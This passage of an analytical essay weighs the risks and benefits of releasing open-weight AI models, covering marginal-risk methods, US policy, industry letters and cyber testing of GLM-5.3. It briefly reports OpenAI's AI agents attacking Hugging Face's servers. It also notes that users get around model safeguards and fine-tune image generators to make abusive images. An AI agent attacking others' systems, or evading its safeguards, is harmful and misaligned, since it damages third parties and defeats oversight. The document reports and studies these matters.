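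So Anthropic's denial is accurate, but its policy could still prevent particular open-weight releases. Giving open-weight and closed models the same test may also affect them differently. A closed model can be tested with its safeguards on, because its developer controls them, while testers of an open-weight model have to consider what it can do after somebody removes its safeguards. Two equally capable models could therefore get different results. Amodei would say that the test should detect this because it is a real difference in risk. A company that publishes weights might object that a competitor designed the test.

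### An invented example

Invented numbers make the disagreement easier to see. Suppose releasing a model's weights gives society 10 units of benefit, delaying the release to test the model loses 1 unit, and a catastrophe loses 1,000. Let p be the chance that the model is dangerous, meaning its release would lead to a catastrophe. The tests catch 80% of dangerous models and never block a safe one.

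If the developer releases the model now, society gains 10 and has a chance p of losing 1,000. On average, releasing now is worth 10 − 1,000p.

If the developer tests first, society always loses 1 from the delay. A safe model then adds 10. The tests catch a dangerous model four times out of five, and the developer doesn't release it, so there is no further gain or loss. Otherwise the developer releases it by mistake, which adds 10 − 1,000, or −990. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, the average is 10(1 − p) − 990 × 0.2p − 1, or 9 − 208p.

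The two options are equally good when 792p = 1. Testing first is better once p exceeds about 0.13%, or roughly one model in 800. A developer could also keep the weights private permanently, which is worth 0 in this example.

| Chance that the model is dangerous | Release now | Test first | Never release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.0 | 8.8 | 0 |
| 0.5% | 5.0 | 8.0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0 | 6.9 | 0 |
| 5% | −40.0 | −1.4 | 0 |

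Testing remains the best choice until p reaches about 4.3%. Above that, testing would miss so many dangerous models that not releasing at all is better. Three people who accept every value in the example, and who care equally about openness and people's lives, could still choose differently if one thinks p is 0.01%, another 1% and the third 10%.

The quality of the tests matters almost as much. If they caught only 20% of dangerous models, testing would be the best choice only when p was between about 0.5% and 1.1%. Below that range the tests wouldn't be worth the delay, and above it a pass wouldn't be enough to justify release. Real tests may not catch the assumed 80% of dangerous models. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".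 Anthropic warned the same month that it might soon be unable to rule out the next level of danger in its own models, even after extensive testing.

Zhang thinks testers could improve their tests by specifying possible attackers' skills, knowledge, organization, equipment, money and time before they begin. An experienced virologist with a laboratory and a teenager with a laptop need very different kinds of help, so testers can learn little about one from a result for the other.

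### Where the probabilities come from

Critics object that nobody knows p. There is no record of past AI catastrophes to show how often they follow a release, and a break-even point of 0.13% suggests a precision no one has. In the Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, two longtime skeptics of environmental doom ask people to examine the actual routes to catastrophe, and the assumptions and mathematics behind claims that look precise. They say they have no special knowledge of AI, but their request doesn't depend on it.

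If the loss from a catastrophe in the invented example is 1 million units instead of 1,000, testing becomes the better choice once p exceeds about one in 800,000. Evidence is unlikely to show that a new model's risk is lower than that. Someone who imagines a large enough disaster can therefore justify almost any restriction, which is part of what worries Narayanan and Kapoor about precautionary rules.

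The harm from delay is uncertain too. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that the greater risk at present is the harm government restrictions would do to innovation and liberty. If testing does 5 units of harm instead of 1, because small developers give up or officials misuse their power, then testing is worthwhile only if p exceeds about 0.6%. The example also leaves out other developers. If one of them publishes an equally dangerous model, holding this one back prevents much less harm.

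These objections are good reasons not to treat the example's answer as a fact about any real model, but they don't show that immediate release is neutral. A developer that publishes without testing is also assuming that p is small, and it can't undo the release if that assumption turns out to be wrong.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea of a fixed chance of disaster, which he compares to rolling "grim cosmic dice". He argues that the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern AI. If so, p would fall as companies screened more DNA orders and hospitals fixed more software, and a release that was reckless one year could be reasonable a few years later. Narayanan and Kapoor want much of the same work done, but they disagree with him about whether governments should be able to stop a release while that work is unfinished.

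Better evidence about how an attack might happen would help both sides. Casper and his coauthors at the Belfer Center conclude with nine predictions about the first major terrorist attack using AI, worded so that events could prove them wrong. These give critics something more concrete to examine than a percentage, although nobody can fully check them until an attack happens.

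## People and companies whose views do not follow the usual division

In November 2023, Gary Marcus came close to asking that model weights not be published, although he has long said that AI companies oversell unreliable systems and might be expected to favor publication. Several people who fear an AI catastrophe are just as hard to classify, and some of the companies that earn the most from closed models have signed a letter defending open ones.

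### Reliability critics who worry about release

Marcus complained in *Where we are right now on open source and potential AI risk* that a giant company was "aggressively pushing open source AI", apparently to raise its profile because it had fallen behind. He didn't name the company, but Meta, which had released Llama 2 that July, fits the description. He wrote that nobody knew for sure that such models wouldn't help people make biological weapons or spread misinformation, and that the company had apparently gone ahead without outside oversight. He called it "terrifying" that one company could make this decision for everybody.

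This is consistent with Marcus's low opinion of the technology, because a model that often gets facts wrong can still write propaganda. One of his readers quotes him as saying he is "much more worried about bad actors deliberately misusing AI". His argument is weak in that he claimed only a "nonzero chance" of massive risk, which one could say about almost any new technology. But he also asked only for more patience in comparing risks and benefits, not for a ban.

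When Kimi K3 arrived in July 2026, he talked about money rather than repeating the warning, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows*. He questioned why American companies were spending $1 trillion on AI when China was spending so much less, and wanted Congress to investigate.

Marcus criticized reckless companies again on September 29, 2026, in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*. The New York Times had just reported that OpenAI executives ignored two employees who raised security concerns months before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. Marcus called this the nightmare he had been warning about for three years, in which a greedy company makes a bad choice and the government does nothing. His complaint was much the same as in 2023, even though OpenAI hadn't published the weights of those models, so releasing weights is only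 one of the company decisions he objects to.

Critics of military AI have their own reason to be wary of open weights. Heidy Khlaaf and her colleagues at the AI Now Institute object to armed forces using commercial models for surveillance and targeting. Their objection also covers closed models, but the developer of a closed model can refuse to allow these uses. In February 2026 Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's demand that it drop its safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon blacklisted the company, Anthropic sued, and a judge blocked the blacklisting in March, according to PPC Land. If Claude's weights had been public, the Pentagon or any other military could have run its own copy and removed the safeguards. But a refusal protects people only while the company keeps refusing and no competitor takes the contract.

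### People who fear catastrophe and still value openness

Elizabeth Seger was the lead author of the 2023 paper that argued for holding back some highly capable models. In October 2026, by then at the Tony Blair Institute, she told MIT Technology Review that the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The two views are compatible, since someone can value openness and still want exceptions. The same article cites experts who think openness can make AI safer, as they believe it has with open-source software.

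*Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 essay from Astral Codex Ten, is neutral on open weights, although its writer counts himself among the people worried about extinction from superintelligence. He sees their political appeal. Only a downloaded model truly belongs to its user, so he thinks open weights could determine whether people become "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs". He also accepts that misuse is a danger.

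One of his reasons is that nobody yet knows how to make an AI system reliably share human aims, so careless hobbyists wouldn't be undermining control that the big companies already have. If those companies did solve the problem, he thinks a takeover by open-weight models would be a limited threat, since the best closed models are about six months ahead. He doubts that open weights can last in the long run, but he'd rather wait for this to become obvious than put political effort into a ban now. He also says that most AI safety organizations have stayed quietly neutral, though he admits he isn't fully up to date on them.

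Another writer who takes the same dangers seriously, thezvi, is not neutral. A July section of his *AI #179 Part 2* is headed "Open Weights Frontier Models Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This". Commenting on the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress on the risks of the most advanced models, he argues that no law can guarantee everyone the right to publish any model they like and also deal with catastrophic risks, because some model might be the catastrophic risk. The logic is hard to dispute, but the Astral Codex Ten writer could accept it and still think that it is too early to limit that right by law, or that other laws matter more.

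### The letter of July 24, 2026

Microsoft and 24 other companies and organizations signed the first version of "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". They included Nvidia, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, shared it in his first post on X, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*.

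Most of the letter is about business. The signatories say open weights let a company use a cheap, specialized model for routine work and pay for the best models only when a problem requires them. They add that open weights create competition and keep customers from being locked into one supplier. On safety, they write that closed models can be "breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". Reliability critics have said this for years, but these companies call AI an "extraordinary technology" and want to see it in every factory and hospital.

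The signatories ask the government to give startups and researchers more computing power, to invest in shared data and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions". They would tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms", which is close to the opposite of Marcus's position in 2023. They don't name any level of ability above which a company should keep a model's weights private. They also defend distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers. Administration officials have accused Chinese companies of copying American models, and Anthropic wants the government to act against industrial-scale distillation. The signatories would address unlawful copying with targeted laws, and Amodei says he would too.

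Within a day, the list had doubled to 50 names, including OpenAI and Google, according to Fast Company Middle East's *The AI industry rallies around open models*. Amazon also signed, Perrigo (2026) reported in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*.

OpenAI's signature on the letter was a surprise, because only days earlier Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, had written on X that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism", which he called "a dystopian hellscape" (quoted in Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). On July 23 journalists pressed another OpenAI executive, Greg Brockman, about a possible ban on Chinese models. He made it clear, without saying so directly, that he didn't support one, telling them that "having more models is a good thing" (Fortune, 2026). Ball may have been speaking only for himself.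 In any case, the letter doesn't commit its signatories to publishing anything, so OpenAI and Google could sign it and keep their best models closed.

Anthropic didn't sign the letter. In his reply, Amodei accepted that open weights widen access, give customers more control and increase competition for some uses. But he doubted that wide access favors defenders, and he disputed the letter's claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop.

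### Who stands to gain

Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) compares chip companies to the people who sell picks and shovels in a gold rush. Every additional model that people want to run creates demand for Nvidia's chips, whoever made it. Nvidia's share price fell when Kimi K3 came out, but Semafor's *Kimi K3 threatens AI business models* (2026) argued that Nvidia's shareholders should have been pleased. The most capable version of Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and running it takes a cluster of Nvidia chips that costs several million dollars.

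The investor Gavin Baker extends this to the rest of the industry in Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment*. If two or three labs dominate and keep 90% margins on running their models, he says, they do very well at the expense of everyone else in the industry. Cheaper models leave more money for the companies that sell electricity, chips, cloud computing and software. Many of the letter's signatories are in those businesses.

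Nvidia and Anthropic also disagree on a separate issue that could affect Nvidia's revenue. Amodei wants the government to stop sales of powerful chips to China. In the three months to July 26, 2026, customers based in China brought Nvidia $7.9 billion, about 8% of its revenue, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang's Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026).

Companies that sell closed models have a lot of revenue to protect from open ones. Cybernews reports in *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* that the European bank Revolut moved 2,000 engineers from Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open-weight models and cut its coding costs by 90%. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Krikorian (2026), says in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* that open models do about a third of the world's AI work but collect only about 4% of the money.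 If both figures are right, customers pay roughly twelve times as much for the same amount of work from a closed model. Some of that difference may be fair, because closed models probably get more of the hard jobs.

Accusations of bad faith are common. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, wrote that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". Yann LeCun, Meta's former AI chief, said in November 2026 that Amodei had been "hyping the dangers" since GPT-2 to make open models illegal and stay in control, according to NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit*.

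Supporters of open weights have also attracted suspicion. Days after the letter, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose members promise to share tools for defending software. Platformer considers it mostly a lobbying effort to present open models as safe while the government thinks about limiting them. Artzi (2026) complains in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that self-interest on all sides has kept the discussion shallow. Among the self-interested he includes Hugging Face and academics like himself, who need open models for their research.

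### Checking a claim instead of dismissing it

Guillaume Princen, who runs Anthropic's business outside the United States, said in October 2026 that open models are inherently riskier. Centrum.cz points out in *Ředitel Anthropic varuje před open source AI modely* that he had an obvious conflict of interest, since Anthropic sells a closed model and was preparing to list its shares. That is a reason to look for evidence that doesn't depend on his word, but such evidence still has to be examined. OpenAI also warns, in the documentation for its own open-weight models, that it loses control of them after release. Because OpenAI had a commercial reason to play this down, its warning is stronger evidence than Princen's remark.

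Krikorian says a developer's power to cut off access is useless against the people Amodei fears, because it applies only to the developer's own customers and those people "were never customers". But the accounts that Anthropic banned in 2026 over possible biological weapons work belonged to customers. Krikorian could respond with a different and better argument, that the banned users can now download an open model.

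LeCun's charge is harder to test because nobody can observe Amodei's motives, but it fits Amodei's public record poorly. In July 2023 he told a Senate subcommittee that open source was beneficial in most scientific fields and that the open models then available posed relatively limited risks, though he worried about where they were heading. He would probably have said less in their favor if he wanted open models outlawed at any cost.

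Interests can also influence what people leave out, even when everything they say is true. The letter's signatories discuss cyberattacks, where they can point to defenders who use open models, but not biological weapons, where their case is weaker. Amodei praises open-weight models that lack dangerous capabilities. The Astral Codex Ten writer notes that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, and that Amodei's statement leaves readers to work out what should happen then.

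### What seems to predict a person's view

People's answers to three questions seem to predict their opinion of open weights better than the camp they belong to. This is an inference from a small number of public statements, not from a survey.

People's views on releasing open models depend partly on how capable they expect the next ones to be. Narayanan and Kapoor became less confident about cybersecurity in 2026, and Lambert publicly asked whether he had been wrong. All three reconsidered part of their case because they had seen what AI agents could do to a company's servers, though none had come to believe that superintelligence was approaching.

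Trust matters at least as much, and people who distrust companies can reach opposite conclusions. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust a few powerful firms and want the technology spread more widely. Marcus distrusts them too, but concludes that no firm should be allowed to decide on its own to spread it. They seem to differ in how much they hope for from the government. Marcus is angry that it does nothing, while Narayanan and Kapoor worry about what it would do with emergency powers. The Cato Institute distrusts the government more than the companies, and its support for open weights doesn't depend on any view about whether AI is reliable.

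People also differ in how much irreversible risk they will accept before anyone has proved harm. A "nonzero chance" was enough for Marcus to ask for a delay. The Astral Codex Ten writer fears a much worse outcome than most of Marcus's readers do, but he is willing to wait and see.

This explanation has an obvious weakness because it is based on the same people it is supposed to explain. A fairer test would put the three questions to a new group and then ask them about a particular release. It would also have to treat companies separately, because what a company sells may predict its position better than its executives' beliefs about AI. Even what a company sells isn't a perfect guide, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all depend on closed models and only Anthropic refused to sign.

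## What marginal risk measures, and how the choice of baseline changes the answer

People disagree about open weights partly because they compare a release with different things. A language model may give accurate information about viruses that cause pandemics, but so does a search engine. Kapoor and colleagues warned in 2024 that researchers could reach opposite conclusions about the same danger if nobody said what the models added to it. They proposed measuring marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what would exist without it. The baseline is whatever the analyst compares the release with, such as web search, closed models or the open models that people have already downloaded.

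### The six steps

Kapoor and colleagues adapted their method from threat modeling, in which computer-security specialists work out who might attack a system and how. An analyst takes one kind of misuse at a time and goes through six steps:

1. Identify the threat. The analyst says what the misuse is, how someone would carry it out, and what resources that person has. A lone hacker and a foreign government would use the same model differently.
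2. Describe the existing risk. Criminals were sending phishing emails long before anyone published a language model, and the analyst needs to know how much harm they did.
3. Describe the existing defenses, such as spam filters and criminal laws.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. An open model might do something that older tools can't, or it might get past or overwhelm the defenses.
5. Ask how easily people could defend themselves against the new risk, including by using open models.
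6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how fast models will improve or how cheap they will be to run.

A model can be very good at a harmful task and still add little risk. For example, a filter that catches phishing emails may catch them whether a person or a model wrote them. By contrast, generated images of child sexual abuse could overwhelm the police who enforce existing laws against them.

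The method also allows other baselines, including hypothetical ones. An analyst could ask how much riskier it is to publish a model's weights than to offer the same model through an online service. Kapoor and colleagues caution against assuming that the online service is safe, because people get around its safeguards too.

### What they found in seven earlier studies

They chose one earlier study for each of seven kinds of misuse and checked it against the six steps. Six of the seven studies did not fully cover the steps.

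A study of biological weapons by Gopal and colleagues clearly described the threat of people without training obtaining and making a virus that could cause a pandemic. But it didn't compare what a model told them with what they could find on the internet, and it didn't mention controls on raw materials or DNA synthesizers. A study of disinformation showed that models make propaganda cheaper to write, but it didn't consider the cost of running fake accounts and avoiding moderators, which Kapoor and colleagues thought was probably much larger. They also scored Seger and colleagues' discussion of cyberattacks, and found no evidence in it that open models had contributed to any attack.

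The one complete study, by Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff, was about images of child sexual abuse. They estimated that realistic generated images made up under 1% of the material on the forums where offenders share it, and found that most of these images came from versions of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model. They also examined the available defenses and explained why several wouldn't work well.

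Kapoor and colleagues said that an incomplete study isn't necessarily flawed. It just doesn't show on its own that open models add risk. A researcher who asks whether a model can write a convincing phishing email may answer that question well without asking how many more people will lose money. They also didn't limit their selection to studies that had tried to compare open models with something else. Their finding shows that in early 2024 there was little good evidence about the size of the added risk, at least in the seven studies they scored, but it doesn't show that the risk is small.

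### Two cases with different answers

Kapoor and colleagues then applied the method to automated bug-finding, in which software searches other programs for security flaws, and to sexual images made of real people without their consent. Both judgments were preliminary and date from 2024.

They judged the added risk from bug-finding to be low. They knew of no evidence that criminals had automated the work with open models, and attackers already had fuzzers and free tools such as Metasploit. Closed models didn't look much safer, because programmers often ask for help finding flaws and a provider can't easily tell an honest request from a criminal one. As an illustration, the authors asked ChatGPT and the open-weight Llama 2 about a piece of code with a recently reported flaw, and both found it. They also expected defenders to benefit more than attackers.

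They judged the added risk from sexual images to be considerable. One Telegram bot had already made more than 100,000 of these images with older techniques, but people could now fine-tune an open image generator to depict a particular person. Once someone shared the fine-tuned model, making the images took much less skill than using Photoshop, and there were already real victims. The developer of a closed generator can block such requests, but users of an open one can easily get around its guardrails.

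The difference comes from what attackers could already do and how well existing defenses worked. Irreversibility doesn't explain it, because nobody can recall either kind of model after release.

The bug-finding judgment has held up less well than the method. It assumed that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and that improving models wouldn't change the balance dramatically. By September 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan were no longer so sure of that. The judgment also covered only finding flaws, and the authors said that writing malicious software needed a separate analysis.

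### One release with three different answers

A hypothetical example shows how much marginal risk depends on the baseline. Suppose the chance of a major attack in a given year would be 1.0% if attackers had only web search. Closed models raise it to 1.2%, because some people get around the safeguards. Open models that are already public raise it to 1.4%. A company now wants to publish a stronger open model, which would raise it to 1.5%.

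| Baseline | Yearly risk at baseline | Yearly risk after the release | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 1.0% | 1.5% | 0.5 points |
| Closed models | 1.2% | 1.5% | 0.3 points |
| Existing open models | 1.4% | 1.5% | 0.1 points |

If no release may add more than 0.2 points, the company passes only when it compares its model with existing open models. All three subtractions are correct, but they have different uses. The 0.1 is how much safer people would be this year if the government blocked this release. The 0.5 is how much all the models together have changed the danger. The 0.3 compares the present with a world in which nobody had published weights. No government can undo that publication, but the figure still helps in judging whether it was a good idea.

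Even an increase of 0.1 percentage points may be large. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends expressing an increase in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. If the attack in the example would kill a million people, that increase means an average of 1,000 more deaths a year.

The same paper describes a problem with including competitors' expected releases in the baseline. Suppose two companies are each about to publish a model that would raise the risk from 1.4% to 1.5%, and releasing both would raise it no further. Each company can truthfully say that its release makes no difference, because the other will publish anyway. Both publish, the risk rises by 0.1 percentage points, and neither company accepts responsibility for the increase.

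### Ten small increases

Now suppose developers release ten models in a row, each adding 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk left by the one before. Every release passes the 0.2-point limit, but together they raise the yearly risk from 1.4% to 2.4%.

The most serious problem with marginal risk as a rule for releases is that each new model can look safe compared with those already available, even as the total risk becomes unacceptable. People who use the idea know about this problem. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, by Alaga and Chen, separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available, and finds that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which one they use.

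OpenAI made this sort of comparison before it released gpt-oss in 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), its researchers judged that the release added little risk, partly because of what existing open-weight models could already do. But they advised developers to consider total (absolute) risk as well, because a series of releases could raise it to a high or critical level without any sudden jump. They admitted that the comparison was uneven, since they couldn't train every rival model for harmful tasks as they had their own. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* objects that OpenAI relied on "a moving target" and its own rules, with no outside oversight. Within weeks of the gpt-oss release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

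One remedy is to keep the baseline constant. If the limit of 0.2 points were always measured from the original 1.4%, the third release would fail. But the company behind the third model could complain that it was being punished for the first two, and blocking its model would still reduce the risk by only 0.1 points. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes this as an unresolved choice. Fixed standards are clear and consistent but could hold back a careful developer while others carry on with weaker safeguards, while moving standards may allow "risk creep".

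European transport regulators use a stricter version of the moving baseline, which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the best existing ones. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) cites this rule as an example of marginal risk in another industry. Because the rule allows no increase in risk, successive approvals can't add up to a large one. However, an open model more capable than its predecessors would often fail such a rule unless defenses had also improved.

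Williams and colleagues were mainly concerned with companies that reserve the right to weaken their safeguards if a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones. They found that, as of October 2025, at least six companies had policies that referred in some way to competitors' models. OpenAI said it would weaken its safeguards only after rigorously confirming what the competitor had done and announcing the change, and would still keep them stronger than the competitor's. Williams and colleagues thought such comparisons were very hard to make because a company knows little about its rivals' models. They also feared that the least responsible company could set the standard for everyone.

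They also think a second dangerous model may add risk even if it is no more capable than the first. Attackers may not know about the first model or may find it hard to use, and two models with different strengths may help them more than either alone. Harmful health advice is a simpler case because it does more damage as more people receive it, even if other models give the same advice.

In *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one writer argues for abandoning the idea of marginal risk because institutions use it to justify unacceptable risk-taking. Since there are only three to ten leading developers, the writer says, each one's share of the risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. A commenter disagreed, giving the example of three developers who each have an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone and, if they do, a 10% chance of having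 made it safe enough. In this example, the first developer to build such an AI determines whether everyone survives.

With these numbers, the chance that at least one developer succeeds is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%, so the chance of disaster is 90% of that, about 89%. If one developer quits and the others carry on as before, the chance of disaster is still about 86%. The commenter is right that one developer's marginal risk can be tiny compared with the total, in this case about 3 percentage points out of 89. But this also supports the writer's complaint, because all three developers could report a marginal risk of 3 points while together they made disaster very likely.

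Courts have faced this problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to make him ill. Each mine's operator could argue that he would have become ill even without the exposure at its mine. Some legal systems would hold all five operators liable.

### What the method leaves out

Kapoor and colleagues concede that their method isn't enough to decide whether to release a model. It can't weigh added risk against added benefit, and it leaves out what society loses when a developer keeps a model private. It also can't account for dangers nobody has thought of yet. It can show that model developers and social media platforms need to cooperate against sexual images, but it can't make them do so.

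Marginal risk leaves out the benefits of a release, and counting them could support either side. A release that adds 0.1 points of risk might be worthwhile if hospitals and schools depend on the model, but reckless if the only benefit is to the company's reputation.

Unknown dangers are harder for supporters of open weights to deal with, because a release can't be undone. The invented table assumes the risk after release is known to be 1.5%. If it could be anywhere between 1.4% and 3%, the difference between the baselines may matter less than the uncertainty about the model.

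Marginal risk also suits some dangers better than others. "Risk thresholds for frontier AI" prefers it where AI worsens an existing problem, such as cyberattacks, rather than creating a new one, such as an AI system that escapes human control. Cyberattacks existed before AI, so an analyst can ask how much worse they have become. If a danger didn't exist before AI, web search can't serve as a baseline, and the added risk is the whole risk. The comparison is therefore of little use to catastrophic-risk advocates who worry mostly about loss of control, though many of their opponents consider it the most important one.

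### Who has to prove what

People can agree on how to calculate marginal risk and still disagree about what to do when its size is unknown. Kapoor and colleagues put most of the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. They recommend that governments fund independent research and, once there is less uncertainty, consider further measures if the marginal risk proves significant. Their example of such a measure is strengthening defenses rather than restricting models. They also say that governments should impose heavy compliance costs on open developers only with sufficient justification.

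This is reasonable, because officials could otherwise block useful research over a frightening story. Kapoor and colleagues don't rule out speculative threats, but they ask researchers who rely on them to explain why the evidence would apply in practice.

The objection is that the evidence may arrive too late. Outsiders are expected to prove the danger, but they usually can't test the model until it is released, and by then nobody can take it back. If a government treats a lack of evidence as permission to publish, a developer that does little testing may face fewer obstacles to release than one that tests thoroughly and reports something worrying.

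David Krueger, the professor who warned that current tests can't show a model is safe, doesn't expect any amount of investment to change this soon, according to Zhang. If he is right, requiring developers to prove their models safe would stop every release, including those of closed models. Supporters of open weights could fairly ask why the requirement should apply only to open models.

A government could ask for more evidence as the possible harm grows. It could allow the release of a small translation model with little paperwork, but require the developer of a model that matched the best closed ones at biology to show what it could do after somebody removed its safeguards. This seems more sensible than putting the whole burden of proof on one side. Someone would still have to decide how much evidence is enough, and Kapoor and colleagues' method has no step for that.

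### How the US government used the idea

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, wrote the July 2024 report on open weights that President Biden had ordered. The agency received 332 public comments. The commenters who discussed marginal risk, including Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, generally supported using it.

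This agreement was only partial, because people had different comparisons in mind. Meta wanted NTIA to compare open models with closed ones and with older technology. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, also wanted a comparison with smaller models, which are harder to control. GitHub, which hosts software projects, concluded that the evidence didn't justify restrictions.

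NTIA set out its own definition in a chapter available online as part of NTIA's *AI Model Weights*. A risk counts as marginal only if it meets three conditions:

- It is greater for models with public weights than for closed models.
- It is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, and from smaller AI models.
- It comes from future open models, over and above those that developers have already published.

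NTIA said the last condition matters most when a government is considering restricting releases. Since a risk has to meet all three conditions, the strictest comparison determines how much of it counts. In the invented example, 0.1 points would count, even though the release looks five times worse when compared with web search.

NTIA cautioned that the existence of other unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model, and wrote that the government should manage the risks of both open and closed models. It compared open models with other systems so that open models wouldn't face stricter rules than alternatives with a similar balance of risks and benefits.

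The agency also admitted that it couldn't measure much of what it had defined. Most research covered models that developers had already released, which provides a baseline but little evidence about the next model. NTIA's full report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), concluded that the evidence was insufficient either to justify restrictions or to rule them out in the future.

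So it recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it and be ready to act. Collecting evidence could include requiring audits where appropriate. Evaluating it meant measuring the capability lag, the time it takes open-weight models to match the abilities of closed ones, and setting benchmarks that could trigger a response. Acting could include restricting access to models. Measuring the lag might help with the problem of late evidence, because today's closed models give some idea of what open ones will soon be able to do. But this only works if the lag is long enough for the government to test the closed model and decide what to do.

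This approach put the immediate burden on people who wanted restrictions, but it also gave the government the job of looking for the evidence they would need.

### What risk managers do with it in 2026

Risk management papers from 2026 treat marginal risk assessment as normal practice, but many criticize how developers use it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that most mature safety-critical industries judge a system against preset limits and a stable baseline. AI developers use many baselines, including human performance, and a shifting baseline can hide a rise in total risk. Zhang adds that results can mislead when analysts don't share a baseline. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is still unclear how much risk open-weight models will pose compared with closed ones. Kapoor and colleagues had identified this as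 the main gap two years earlier.

The most detailed attempt to combine the different approaches is *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, from China. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) wrote it for Concordia AI, which works on AI safety, and Z.AI, which publishes the weights of its GLM models. They want developers to compare each open-weight release with existing tools and closed models, which they say most evaluations still don't do systematically. A model that exceeds the best closed models would get the most testing, including an outside audit, while one well below them would need only simpler checks.

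On its own, this would have the same weakness as any moving baseline. If the best closed models keep improving, a model that needed an outside audit one year could count as "well below" them the next, though it would be just as useful to an attacker. But Tse and colleagues also want absolute limits, or "red lines". They say a developer should suspend the release of any model that crosses one, and should regularly review whether a series of individually acceptable releases has increased total risk too much.

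They would also set lower limits for open-weight models than for closed ones, because developers lose control of a model once they release its weights. Like Seger and colleagues, they think a model could become acceptable to publish as society's defenses improve.

Tse and colleagues reverse the burden of proof for loss of control. They leave it off their list of risks that open release makes worse because they see no substantial evidence that the risk is greater when weights are published than when they are kept private. They promise to add it if such evidence appears. Someone who fears loss of control would reply that waiting for evidence makes less sense for this danger than for any other.

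### Which disagreements it can settle

Marginal risk is most useful against careless arguments. A model's ability to explain how anthrax spreads doesn't make it dangerous if the same explanation is in any encyclopedia. Open models do add something new when users can fine-tune them to make sexual images of a classmate, since a closed service would block that request. Considering marginal risk also stops people from treating "cybersecurity" as a single danger, when finding a flaw, writing malware and sending phishing emails may each need a different answer.

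People who agree on the threat, the attacker and the baseline can settle much of their disagreement by experiment. They could give one group of volunteers web search and another group the model, then compare how far each gets with a harmless version of the task. Reliability critics and catastrophic-risk advocates could both learn from either result.

Experiments can't determine whether the baseline should be the web or last month's open models, or whether an extra 0.1 points is too much. Those choices depend on what risks people should have to accept and who is responsible for the total. A developer that names its baseline and reports the total risk beside the increase at least lets others see which choice it has made. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers name the baseline, and also want them to be ready to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable. That would require competing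 companies to cooperate, which no single company's risk assessment can achieve.

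## Evidence on cyberattacks, biological weapons and abusive images

Researchers have tested open-weight models more thoroughly for hacking than for most other misuse. Much of the recent evidence concerns GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, announced in August 2026. Z.ai said it would wait two weeks before publishing the weights because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It used the time for more testing and stronger controls, then published the weights.

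### What the tests of GLM-5.3 measured

An exploit is code that uses a flaw in a program to make it do something its owner never intended. Building an exploit is a separate task from finding the flaw, and has usually required a specialist. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, describes ExploitBench as a measure of how well models build exploits. Testers give a model a flaw in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages, and see whether it can build a complete exploit.

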